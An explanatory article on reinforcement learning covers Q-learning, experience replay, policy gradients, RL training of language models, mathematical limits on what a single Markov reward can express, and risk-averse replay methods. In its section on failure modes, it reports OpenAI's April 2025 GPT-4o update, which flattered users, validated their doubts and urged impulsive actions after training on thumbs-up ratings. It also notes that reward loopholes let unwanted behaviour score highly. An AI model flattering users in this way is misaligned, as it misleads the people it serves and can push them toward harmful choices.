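# Steering reinforcement learning through training priorities and constraints, and the limits of doing so

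## How reinforcement learning works and where it can be steered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number it receives for its actions. The method has produced world-class players of Go and chess, and AI companies use it to train language models. Designers normally steer what the system learns by writing the reward, but some of their objectives for the trained system are hard or even impossible to express as a single number. They then turn to training priorities, the settings that determine how much an experience, a situation or an objective counts in training, and to constraints, which limit some measured harm or expense.

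### States, actions and return

At each step the learner observes a state, such as the position on a chessboard, and takes an action. The environment returns a reward and the next state. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The rule may involve chance, so in a given state the learner might choose one action 70% of the time and another 30%. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game.

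*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a person supplies the right answer for each training example. In reinforcement learning, nobody needs to know the right action or have a formula for the reward, as long as the reward can be measured. For example, no one can calculate a computer program's running speed exactly in advance, because it depends on the hardware, but it can be measured with a clock.

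What the learner maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows its effect. A learner moves up or down a column of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts in the top square and walks straight down receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If it turns back once on the way, the reward comes two steps later and the return falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The best policy is therefore to go straight to the bottom exit, even though the reward has no term for speed.

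The discount can also change which exit the best policy leads to. Suppose the top exit gave a reward of 0.5. From the top square, walking down would still be better with γ = 0.9, because it is worth 0.81. With γ = 0.6 the same walk is worth only 0.36, so the best policy is to leave by the top. Murphy notes that γ can be read as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

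### Learning by estimating values

A Q-value is the estimated return of taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. A learner with accurate Q-values has an easy job: it takes the action with the highest one. Q-learning builds these estimates out of single steps. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the learner makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

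where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as currently estimated. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was from that target, and the learning rate η sets how much of the gap the update closes.

Suppose every estimate in the column of squares starts at 0 and η = 1. In the first episode, the learner wanders until it happens to leave by the bottom, and the estimate for going down from the bottom square rises to 1. In the second, it steps from the middle square to the bottom one, and the target for that step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the top square gets its value from the middle one.

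| Square | Down, after episode 1 | Down, after episode 2 | Down, after episode 3 | Up, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Down now has a higher estimated value than up in every state. The learner had to reach the exit by chance before it could learn this, so it must sometimes try actions that look poor. A common rule is to take the best action it knows most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

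Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if its estimates are in a table with one entry for each state and action, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Most interesting problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Replay buffers

The Q-learning update uses only s, a, r and s′, and it works whichever policy produced them. A learner can therefore store past steps in a replay buffer, typically a fixed-size queue that drops its oldest entries, and train on them again. DQN, the 2015 system that beat human players at various Atari video games, trained its network this way. Reusing steps reduces the need for interaction with the environment, which is often the part of training that takes the most resources. Sampling the buffer at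 random also mixes steps from different episodes, which makes training steadier than using consecutive steps that are nearly identical.

Prioritised experience replay draws steps from the buffer more often if their last prediction was far off. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to its error plus a small constant, all raised to a power α. At α = 1, a step with an error of 0.8 is drawn about four times as often as one with an error of 0.2, and at α = 0 all steps are equally likely. Jaeger and Geiger count this as an automatic curriculum, because the mix of training data follows what the network has not yet learned. A designer can also base priority on anything else the buffer records.

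### Learning by adjusting probabilities

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the learner samples an action from those probabilities, and the update makes actions that turned out well more likely. In chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every move of a won game becomes more likely and every move of a lost game less likely. This is crude because a perfect opening becomes less likely if a later blunder loses the game. Such errors average out slowly, over many games.

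Comparison with a baseline reduces the noise. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the average return after that action and V(s) the average return from the state, in both cases under the current policy. For each sampled action, the network's parameters θ then move in proportion to

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises it. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the more the policy changes. In the column of squares, a policy that chooses up or down with equal probability at every step has an average return of 0.378 from the middle square. The average is 0.603 if its first move is down and 0.153 if it is up. The advantages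 are therefore +0.225 for down and −0.225 for up, so the policy becomes more likely to move down from that square.

These averages depend on the current policy, so data from an older policy estimates them inaccurately. The plain method therefore discards its data after each update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard method for language models, makes several updates from each batch. It reweights each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

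### Training a language model

A language model is already a policy, since it reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the simplest description, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there. Shen and colleagues use a finer description, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The two descriptions agree because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that value-based methods such as Q-learning need extra design work, because the model's parameters define a policy and not a table of values.

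OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop as the company ran it for ChatGPT. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings come from several kinds of source:

- For mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with the known one or run tests on the code, and pay 1 or 0.
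- For tasks without a checkable answer, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual formula turns a difference d between two scores into a predicted chance of preference, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a lead of one point means about 73%.
- Another language model can act as the grader, following written instructions on what counts as a good response.

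A model trained hard against any of these reward signals can overfit to it. Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy. The standard measure of this drift is the KL divergence. The baseline for the advantage may come from a separate value network or, in the widely used method GRPO, from other answers to the same prompt.

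GRPO normally uses each answer for one update and then discards it, which is wasteful because generating answers takes a lot of computation. Experience replay, a technique from the era of Atari games, stores answers for reuse. Simply keeping old answers does not work well, however, because a language model's policy changes quickly, and Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, warn that stale answers can destabilise training. Their buffer removes answers past a certain age, always keeps the fresh answers in each batch, and favours stored answers with large advantages, positive or negative. With Qwen3 base models of three sizes, it beat both plain GRPO and naive replay on five mathematics benchmarks. *ReFlow* (2026) adds replay to the same kind of training, mainly to save computation, and lets the user change its filter and sampler.

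### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who lacks the perfect reward still has at least five places to act:

- The experiences replayed: the designer can make some stored steps, such as accidents, come out of the buffer more often than others.
- The levels trained on: where a task has many variants, such as randomly generated mazes, the designer can choose which of these levels come up and how often.
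- The ranking of objectives: the designer can keep a separate reward for each objective and let a lower-ranked one decide only between actions that are equally good, or nearly so, on the higher-ranked ones.
- The price on a cost: the designer can measure harm or expense as a cost, separate from the reward, and charge the learner a price for it that rises while the cost is over its limit.
- The weighting or gating of several rewards: the designer can add rewards together in chosen proportions, or pay one of them only if the learner has first met a more important requirement.

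Shen and colleagues offer a useful way to sort such interventions. Policy gradient methods maximise the average reward over trajectories, which are full records of episodes, so a designer can change either which trajectories enter the average or what reward each one carries. Replay and the choice of levels change the trajectories, while penalties, weights and gates change the reward. A strict ranking of objectives does neither, because it compares policies on one objective at a time instead of maximising a single average.

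### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that training does not reach the chosen objective. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a beginner that learns chess by playing random moves against a grandmaster-level program. It loses every game and receives a reward of −1 each time, so the data give it no way to tell better moves from worse ones. Training can also miss the objective while the reward rises. Designers often add intermediate rewards to help the learner, and these can contain loopholes that let simple, unwanted behaviours score highly. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the designer got the intended result.

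A side effect is a change in something the intervention was not meant to affect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Most pre-release evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Because several changes were made at once, the case does not isolate the effect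 of the new reward, but it shows how a side effect can escape notice when tests cover only what the designer set out to improve.

Instability means that training fails to settle. Estimates may grow without limit, behaviour may swing back and forth, or a policy that had been improving may collapse. Q-learning with a neural network is prone to instability because the network supplies part of its own target. The risk arises when training combines approximate values, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy. Murphy gives a classic example with seven states in which every reward is 0. The correct value of every state is therefore 0, and the approximation can represent that exactly, yet the parameters grow without limit when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. One common remedy is to compute the targets from an older, frozen copy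 of the network.

Policy gradient methods can collapse as well. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single spike in the learning rate irreversibly ruined PPO's training on a simulated running task, while two methods that learn Q-values, SAC and TD3, continued to train. All three had earned similar returns before the spike, so the difference could not be predicted from returns. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports experiments that tried to make a reasoning model briefer by giving it a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty for length in wrong ones. Every run with the penalty collapsed, even at the smallest weight tested, 0.01: reasoning shrank below a set length, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. One run with the bonus alone also collapsed midway. In language-model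 training, the symptoms of collapse include a stalled reward and abnormal growth in the KL divergence. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), they often appear only after long training, when the run has already used much of its computing budget.

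## Objectives that no single reward can express

Some objectives are mathematically impossible to express with a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but on nothing earlier in the episode. Other objectives are hard to turn into a reward only because the designer does not know enough about the task.

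### What it means to express an objective

Under a weak definition, a reward expresses an objective if it makes the wanted policy optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return. Such a reward always exists when the wanted policy takes one fixed action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) constructs one by giving the learner a reward of +1 whenever it takes that action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write this reward would already know the right action in every state and would have little need for reinforcement learning.

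A stronger definition requires the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. Skalse and Abate (2024) mainly use this definition in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to favour better imperfect policies over worse ones. The definition also fits Abel and Ho's (2026) argument in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents.

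### A limit on expected cost

Even a problem with one state and two actions can have a best permitted policy that no Markov reward makes uniquely optimal. In one example, action A gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B gives 0 for both, and the expected cost per step may not exceed 0.3. A policy that plays A with probability p has an expected reward and expected cost of p, so the best permitted policy plays A 30% of the time.

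The obvious way to write this as one number is reward minus w times cost, where w is a fixed price. The expected value is then p(1 − w):

| Price w | Always A | A 30% of the time | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |

Any penalty below 1 makes "always A" the best policy, and any penalty above 1 makes "always B" the best. At exactly 1, all policies tie. Other reward formulas have the same problem. If a reward gives a for action A and b for action B, a policy that chooses A with probability p has expected value pa + (1 − p)b. This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1 unless a = b, in which case all policies tie.

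Skalse and Abate prove the general version. Under any Markov reward, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from those sets, in any proportions. A policy that requires particular proportions, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, can therefore never be the only optimal one.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, takes apart a tempting argument to the contrary. At the right price, the best permitted policy is among those that maximise reward minus price times cost, so it may seem enough to find that price and then train as usual. In the two-action example the right price is 1, and the 30% policy is indeed optimal there. So is "always A", which costs more than three times the limit. (Algorithms that keep adjusting the price during training are a separate matter, taken up later.)

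The best probability can also depend on where episodes begin. In another of Szepesvári's examples, a learner on the left can stay or move right, and a learner on the right must stay. Moving right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on a second one, whose average must be at least 0. Starting on the right earns 1 on both, and staying on the left earns 0 on both. Suppose only the first step counts. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from there two-thirds of the time, but if 75% do, it moves right only one-third of the time. An ordinary problem with a single reward always has a policy that is best from every starting state.

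A designer may not want a policy that acts randomly. Szepesvári points out that random behaviour, for instance in a driverless car, is hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for. But in the two-action example, the only deterministic policy that stays within the limit is "always B", which earns a reward of 0 instead of 0.3. In larger problems, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

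### Several objectives, attitudes to risk, and what could happen

Skalse and Abate study three classes of objective and, for each one, give the condition under which a Markov reward can rank policies as the designer does.

**Several objectives at once.** A driverless taxi might have separate rewards for safety, punctuality and energy use. The designer needs some rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on these k rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if a weighted sum of the k rewards does. One direction is obvious, because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward. The proof of the other runs roughly as follows:

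1. List how often a policy takes each action in each state, in expectation and with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return on any reward is a linear function of this list: multiply each frequency by its reward and add up.
2. Suppose some single reward R reproduces the ranking. The ranking depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, so two policies that agree on all of these tie, and they must have the same return under R.
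3. It follows that any change in the frequencies that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ as they were also leaves the return under R as it was. If a change is too large to lead from one real policy to another, shrinking it far enough makes it fit, and linearity carries the conclusion back to the full-sized change.
4. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions.

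The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. It excludes many natural rules, such as judging a policy by its worst return, counting how many targets it reaches, or maximising one return once another has reached a threshold. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

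A single reward also cannot express a strict ranking of objectives, unless the lower ones add nothing new. If safety ranks above punctuality, for example, a large enough gain in punctuality still outweighs a small enough loss of safety, whatever finite weight safety has. With finitely many states and actions, a very large weight on safety makes the right policy optimal, but how large it must be depends on the environment, and some of the other policies are still ranked in the wrong order.

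**Attitudes to risk.** Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens out as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble about 707. A designer might similarly want the learner to maximise the expected square root of its return. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can do this. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express any curved transformation of the return.

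A curved utility makes the value of the next unit of return depend on how much the learner has already accumulated, but a Markov reward must be the same whenever the same step is taken. Under the square root, for example, the first unit of return adds 1 to utility and the second adds only 0.41. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those impossible in a given environment. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a branching tree, a designer could build the curve into the reward, but that takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another one.

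Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it depends on what could happen as well as what does happen. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which the learner can satisfy without ever returning. Suppose a door locks behind a robot in one building but not in another. The same step through the door should be penalized only in the first building.

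An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, because the designer can work out what is possible there and set the reward accordingly. But no single reward can express the task in all environments, unless the reference to what is possible doesn't affect how policies are ranked. For the instruction about returning, the designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable, even though reinforcement learning is usually meant for environments nobody has mapped. Modal tasks are still attractive for safety. A robot trained in simulation may be safer in the real world if it has learned to avoid states from which an accident could quickly follow, since the simulation may understate the danger.

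### Tasks that defeat every Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the learner's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If episodes can start in any square, a reward that makes all four optimal makes every action optimal in every square, so a zigzag is optimal too. The smallest version has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action twice.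 Another kind of task requires a particular action in a state that the policy never reaches, so returns from the starting state cannot depend on that action.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm calculates how often each one visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for the reward that puts the acceptable policies ahead by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. They ran the test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

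A single reward can express some forms of caution. The algorithm built one for two extremely cautious policies on a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. When next to the fire, these policies choose a move that cannot end in it and rely on a slip to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the new reward, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. However, the designer had to specify the cautious policies in advance, and some tasks that can be expressed in each of two environments have no single reward that works in both.

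### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions, and they judge policies by the histories they eventually produce. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may differ from step to step, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

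- Completeness: given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same Z, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
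- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the designer prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. The fifth then makes the utility a discounted sum. For two histories h and h′ it gives

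u(t·h) − u(t·h′) = γ(t) [ u(h) − u(h′) ]

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front. Let h′ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

The two-action example violates independence. The designer prefers B to "always A" because "always A" exceeds the cost limit. Suppose each option is mixed with B, with 30% weight on the option and 70% on B. Mixing "always A" with B gives an expected cost of 0.3, which is allowed, and an expected reward of 0.3. Mixing B with itself gives B, which earns 0. The designer now prefers the mixture that contains A, so the preference has reversed. The example also violates continuity. The designer prefers the 30% policy to B, and B to "always A", but no mixture of the 30% policy and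 "always A" is exactly as good as B, because adding even the smallest chance of "always A" to the 30% policy pushes the cost over the limit.

Judging a policy by its lowest expected return across several rewards also violates independence. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 1 and 0 on two rewards, and another has 0 and 1. Both score 0, yet an even mixture of them scores 0.5.

If a preference satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward can still express it. That reward is the change in utility at each step, and it may depend on the whole history. Letting the reward depend on history can therefore make up for a failure of the fifth axiom, but not of the other four.

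| Objective | What it breaks | Can memory repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honour values that cannot be compared | Completeness | No |
| Keep expected cost at or below 0.3 | Independence and continuity | No |
| Maximise the lowest of several expected returns | Independence | No |
| Rank objectives strictly | Continuity | No |
| Maximise the expected square root of the return | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
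| Always move in the same direction | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Act a certain way in a state never reached | The assumption that only histories matter | No |
| Stay able to return to the start | The same assumption | No, though knowledge of the environment can |

Bowling and colleagues also discuss a learner that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the objective heavily penalizes the variance of the total, the learner should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires remembering what that was. They attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom. A variance penalty also violates independence, because the variance of a mixture is generally not the average of the variances.

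Whether the reward hypothesis survives depends on how binding the axioms are. Transitivity is hard to give up, since without it a goal can rank outcomes in a circle. Completeness is more open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. The usual defence of independence is that only one branch of a lottery comes true, so what would have happened in the other should not matter. A limit on expected cost connects the branches, because a low cost in one allows a high cost in the other. Pollution permits and risk budgets work this way, though someone who thinks harm should trade against other things at a fixed rate can call that irrational.

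### Steering between ordinary policies

Mannor and Shimkin (2001), in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to pursue such objectives with ordinary reward-maximising policies. Their learner receives a list of numbers, the reward vector, at each step and tries to bring the vector's long-run average into a target set. In their example, a controller keeps the average temperature within a range by turning on the cooler when the average so far is too high and the heater when it is too low, without having to find a setting that holds the temperature steady.

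With several quantities, the procedure is:

1. Whenever the system returns to a chosen reference state, compute the average reward vector so far.
2. If the average is in the target set, act in any way until the next return.
3. If not, find the nearest point of the target set and the direction u that leads to it.
4. Until the next return, follow a policy that maximises the single reward u·m, where m is the reward vector at each step.

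The reward u·m is a weighted sum, so standard algorithms can learn each of these policies. There are infinitely many directions, but finitely many are enough if the designer accepts a slightly larger target set.

In the two-action example, the target is an average reward of at least 0.3 and an average cost of at most 0.3. When the share of A so far is below 0.3, the nearest point in the target has more reward, so the learner uses a policy that always plays A. When the share is above 0.3, the nearest point has less cost, so the learner uses a policy that always plays B. A learner that starts with A plays A, B, B, B, A, B, B, A, B, B. It has then played A in exactly three of ten steps, although neither policy mixes the two actions.

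Mannor and Shimkin proved that the average approaches the slightly enlarged target, even if an adversary controls part of the environment. The proof requires that, from any average outside the target, some policy can push the average towards it whatever the adversary does. They tested the method on a simulated greenhouse with a joint target for temperature and humidity, using nine directions. The average moved towards the target set and then stayed mostly along its edge. Without an adversary, a fixed randomised policy, such as the 30% policy here, can reach the same targets, but the designer has to find the right probabilities. Their longer paper, *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004), handles the case where the designer does not know in advance what is achievable. The learner then aims for the smallest attainable set in a nested family, which covers maximising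 reward under a cost limit.

The guarantee has two weaknesses for safety. It covers only the long-run average, so the average cost can be far over the limit early on. In the example, it is 1 after the first step. The guarantee also assumes that the system keeps returning to the reference state whatever anyone does, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents.

### Adding memory to the state

Steering does not contradict the impossibility results, because its choice of action depends on the running average, which is not part of the usual state. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state left out necessary information. If the state includes the running average, the steering rule becomes a policy with a fixed action in each state, and a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. Similarly, if the state includes the learner's first move, a reward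 can favor keeping to that direction. Abel and Ho cite research from 2025 that adds a running total, or "stock", to the state, which allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

The reply is correct for every objective that breaks only the fifth axiom, but memory adds many states. With two actions there are more than a million possible histories of 20 steps, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. A summary adds far fewer states. Tracking the number of steps and the number of times the learner has played A requires only 231 combinations over the same 20 steps. These combinations still multiply the number of ordinary states, and a table of Q-values grows in proportion. The designer also has to know in advance which summary the objective requires.

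Using memory to express a limit on expected cost as a reward changes the objective. A designer could let the state record the steps and the uses of A so far, and give a reward of −1 for any use beyond three in every ten steps. An ordinary reward can express that rule, but the rule caps the cost that actually occurs. When an episode lasts a single step, there is no past to remember, and a cap of 0.3 on the cost of each episode forbids A altogether, while a limit of 0.3 on the expected cost allows it 30% of the time. A designer who wants to limit expected cost has to keep the cost separate from the reward and impose the limit as a constraint.

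## Making an agent cautious by choosing which memories it replays

A designer can make a learner more cautious by choosing which past steps it replays, without changing its reward. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) proposed replaying the bad outcomes of unpredictable actions far more often than they occur. The learner then underrates those actions and tends to choose more predictable ones. Szlak and Shamir wanted to change the final policy, whereas most replay schemes aim to speed up learning.

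### The algorithm

The method builds on Q-learning with a table of values. A "move" here means one particular action in one particular state. After some initial exploration, which puts the first entries in the buffer, each iteration does one of two things:

1. With probability v, the learner draws a stored step, using replay weights that favour some steps over others, and updates the Q-value of that move.
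2. With probability 1 − v, it takes a real step, makes the same kind of update, stores the step and recalculates the weights.

For a step in which move (s, a) earned reward r and led to state s′, the replay weight is

w(s, a, s′, r) = [ Var(s, a) / Σ Var ] × [ e^(−βr) / Σ e^(−βr′) ] × 1/n

The first factor is the variance of the rewards observed for this move, divided by the sum of these variances over all moves, so a move that always earns the same reward is never replayed. The second factor makes low rewards more likely to be replayed, and its sum runs over the distinct rewards that the move has earned. In the third factor, n is the number of distinct next states that have followed this move and reward.

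The parameter β sets how strongly replay favours bad outcomes. Szlak and Shamir used β = 5. If a move has earned both −1 and −12, this value makes the worse outcome e⁵⁵ (almost 10²⁴) times as likely to be replayed. A replay of that move therefore practically always shows its worst outcome, even if that outcome has happened only once. A negative β would favour the best outcomes and make the learner bolder.

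The formula uses the variance of the immediate reward, not of the whole return. Szlak and Shamir chose this partly because penalising the variance of the return can produce strange policies. For example, after a lucky start, a learner might seek low rewards to keep its total close to average.

### What the values converge to

Szlak and Shamir prove that the Q-values converge if the replay weights settle to fixed limits and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The weights above do settle, because the observed variances approach the true ones and the learner eventually sees every possible outcome of every move.

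The proof treats each set of weights as defining an altered environment, in which outcomes have different probabilities. If q is the real probability of an outcome after a move, its altered probability is

[ (1 − v) q + v w ] / [ (1 − v) + v W ]

where w is the outcome's replay weight and W is the total weight of all outcomes of that move, which equals the move's share of the variance. Each altered environment has exactly one correct table of Q-values, because every round of updating shrinks the distance between any two tables by a factor of at least γ. As the weights settle, so does the altered environment, and the learner's values approach the correct ones for it. They remain wrong for the real environment however long training continues.

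A second theorem describes when this changes the learner's choice. Suppose that move a is the best one in its state under ordinary Q-learning and has nearly all of the reward variance in the environment. The learner switches to another action b if a's lead over b is smaller than the sum of three terms:

- v(R − r_min), where R is the average immediate reward of a and r_min is its worst reward.
- γ times the amount by which replay lowers the value of the states that a usually leads to.
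- vγ times the difference between the average value of those states and the average value of the states that follow the worst reward.

A gamble that earns 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4 earns 20 on average. With v = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 120 = 60. If the gamble always leads to the same next state, and the value of that state has not changed, the other two terms are zero. The learner then switches to any alternative whose value was less than 60 below the gamble's.

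Szlak and Shamir suggest that if the learner does not switch, the variance came from outcomes that were fairly good compared with the alternatives, so staying is not dangerous. Whether this is true depends on v. At v = 0.1 the first term is only 12, so the learner would keep choosing the gamble over an alternative valued 15 lower, even though the gamble still loses 100 four times in ten.

### Two grid worlds

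Szlak and Shamir tested the method in two small grids, with v = 0.5, β = 5 and 50,000 episodes from random starting squares.

The first grid is 4 by 5, and the learner always moves in the direction it selects. Reaching the goal earns 150 and an ordinary step earns −1, but some moves on the shortest route are gambles with the odds above. Ordinary Q-learning took the shortest route, which has the higher expected return. With biased replay, the learner took a slightly longer route around the gambles.

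In the second grid, a 4-by-6 one, a cliff lies between the start and the goal. The reward is −12 for falling off, 10 for reaching the goal, and −1 for any other step. Actions fail 10% of the time and send the learner in a random direction, except for moves into the goal. The ordinary Q-learner walked along the edge, while the learner with biased replay kept farther away.

Two older risk-averse methods each succeeded in only one of the grids. Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 method leaves the data alone but gives more weight to bad surprises, multiplying the error in each Q-learning update by 1 + κ if the outcome was worse than expected and by 1 − κ if it was better. Szlak and Shamir tried values of κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 500,000 episodes. In the cliff world, every resulting policy either walked along the edge or jumped off immediately. Jumping can make sense if the agent is so pessimistic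 that it expects to fall anyway, because it avoids the penalties for further steps.

Gaskett's 2003 method maximises the return under the worst sequence of states a policy could lead to. In the first grid, each policy leads to only one sequence, so the method has no worse one to guard against and learns the same route as ordinary Q-learning.

| Method | Grid with gambles | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Through the gambles | Along the edge |
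| Biased replay | Around them | Away from the edge |
| Stronger reaction to bad surprises | Around them | Along the edge, or jumps |
| Worst sequence of states | Through the gambles | Away from the edge |

Szlak and Shamir published the learned routes but not the returns or the number of falls, so we don't know how much safer the agent became or how much return it lost.

The cliff world also shows that variance is an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose a slip is equally likely to go in any of the four directions. A step along the edge then ends in a fall 2.5% of the time, and its reward has a variance of about 2.9. A step aimed at the cliff ends in a fall 92.5% of the time, and its reward has a variance of about 8.4. The method therefore replays the step at the cliff, which ordinary Q-learning already avoids, almost three times as often as the step along the edge.

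### How caution changes as risks multiply

Because replay weights depend on each move's share of the total variance, a new risk in one place can reduce the learner's caution in another. Szlak and Shamir do not work out the size of this effect, but it follows from their equations. Suppose k moves are all gambles of ±100 with the same odds as before. Each has a share of 1/k of the variance, and practically every replay shows a loss of 100. With v = 0.5, the average reward that the learner sees for each gamble is

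[ 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (1/k) × (−100) ] / [ 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/k) ] = (20k − 100) / (k + 1)

This is −40 for a single gamble, 0 for five and about 9 for ten. As k grows, it approaches the true average of 20. With five or more gambles, each one again looks better than an ordinary step, which earns −1. The second theorem avoids this problem by assuming that one move has nearly all the variance.

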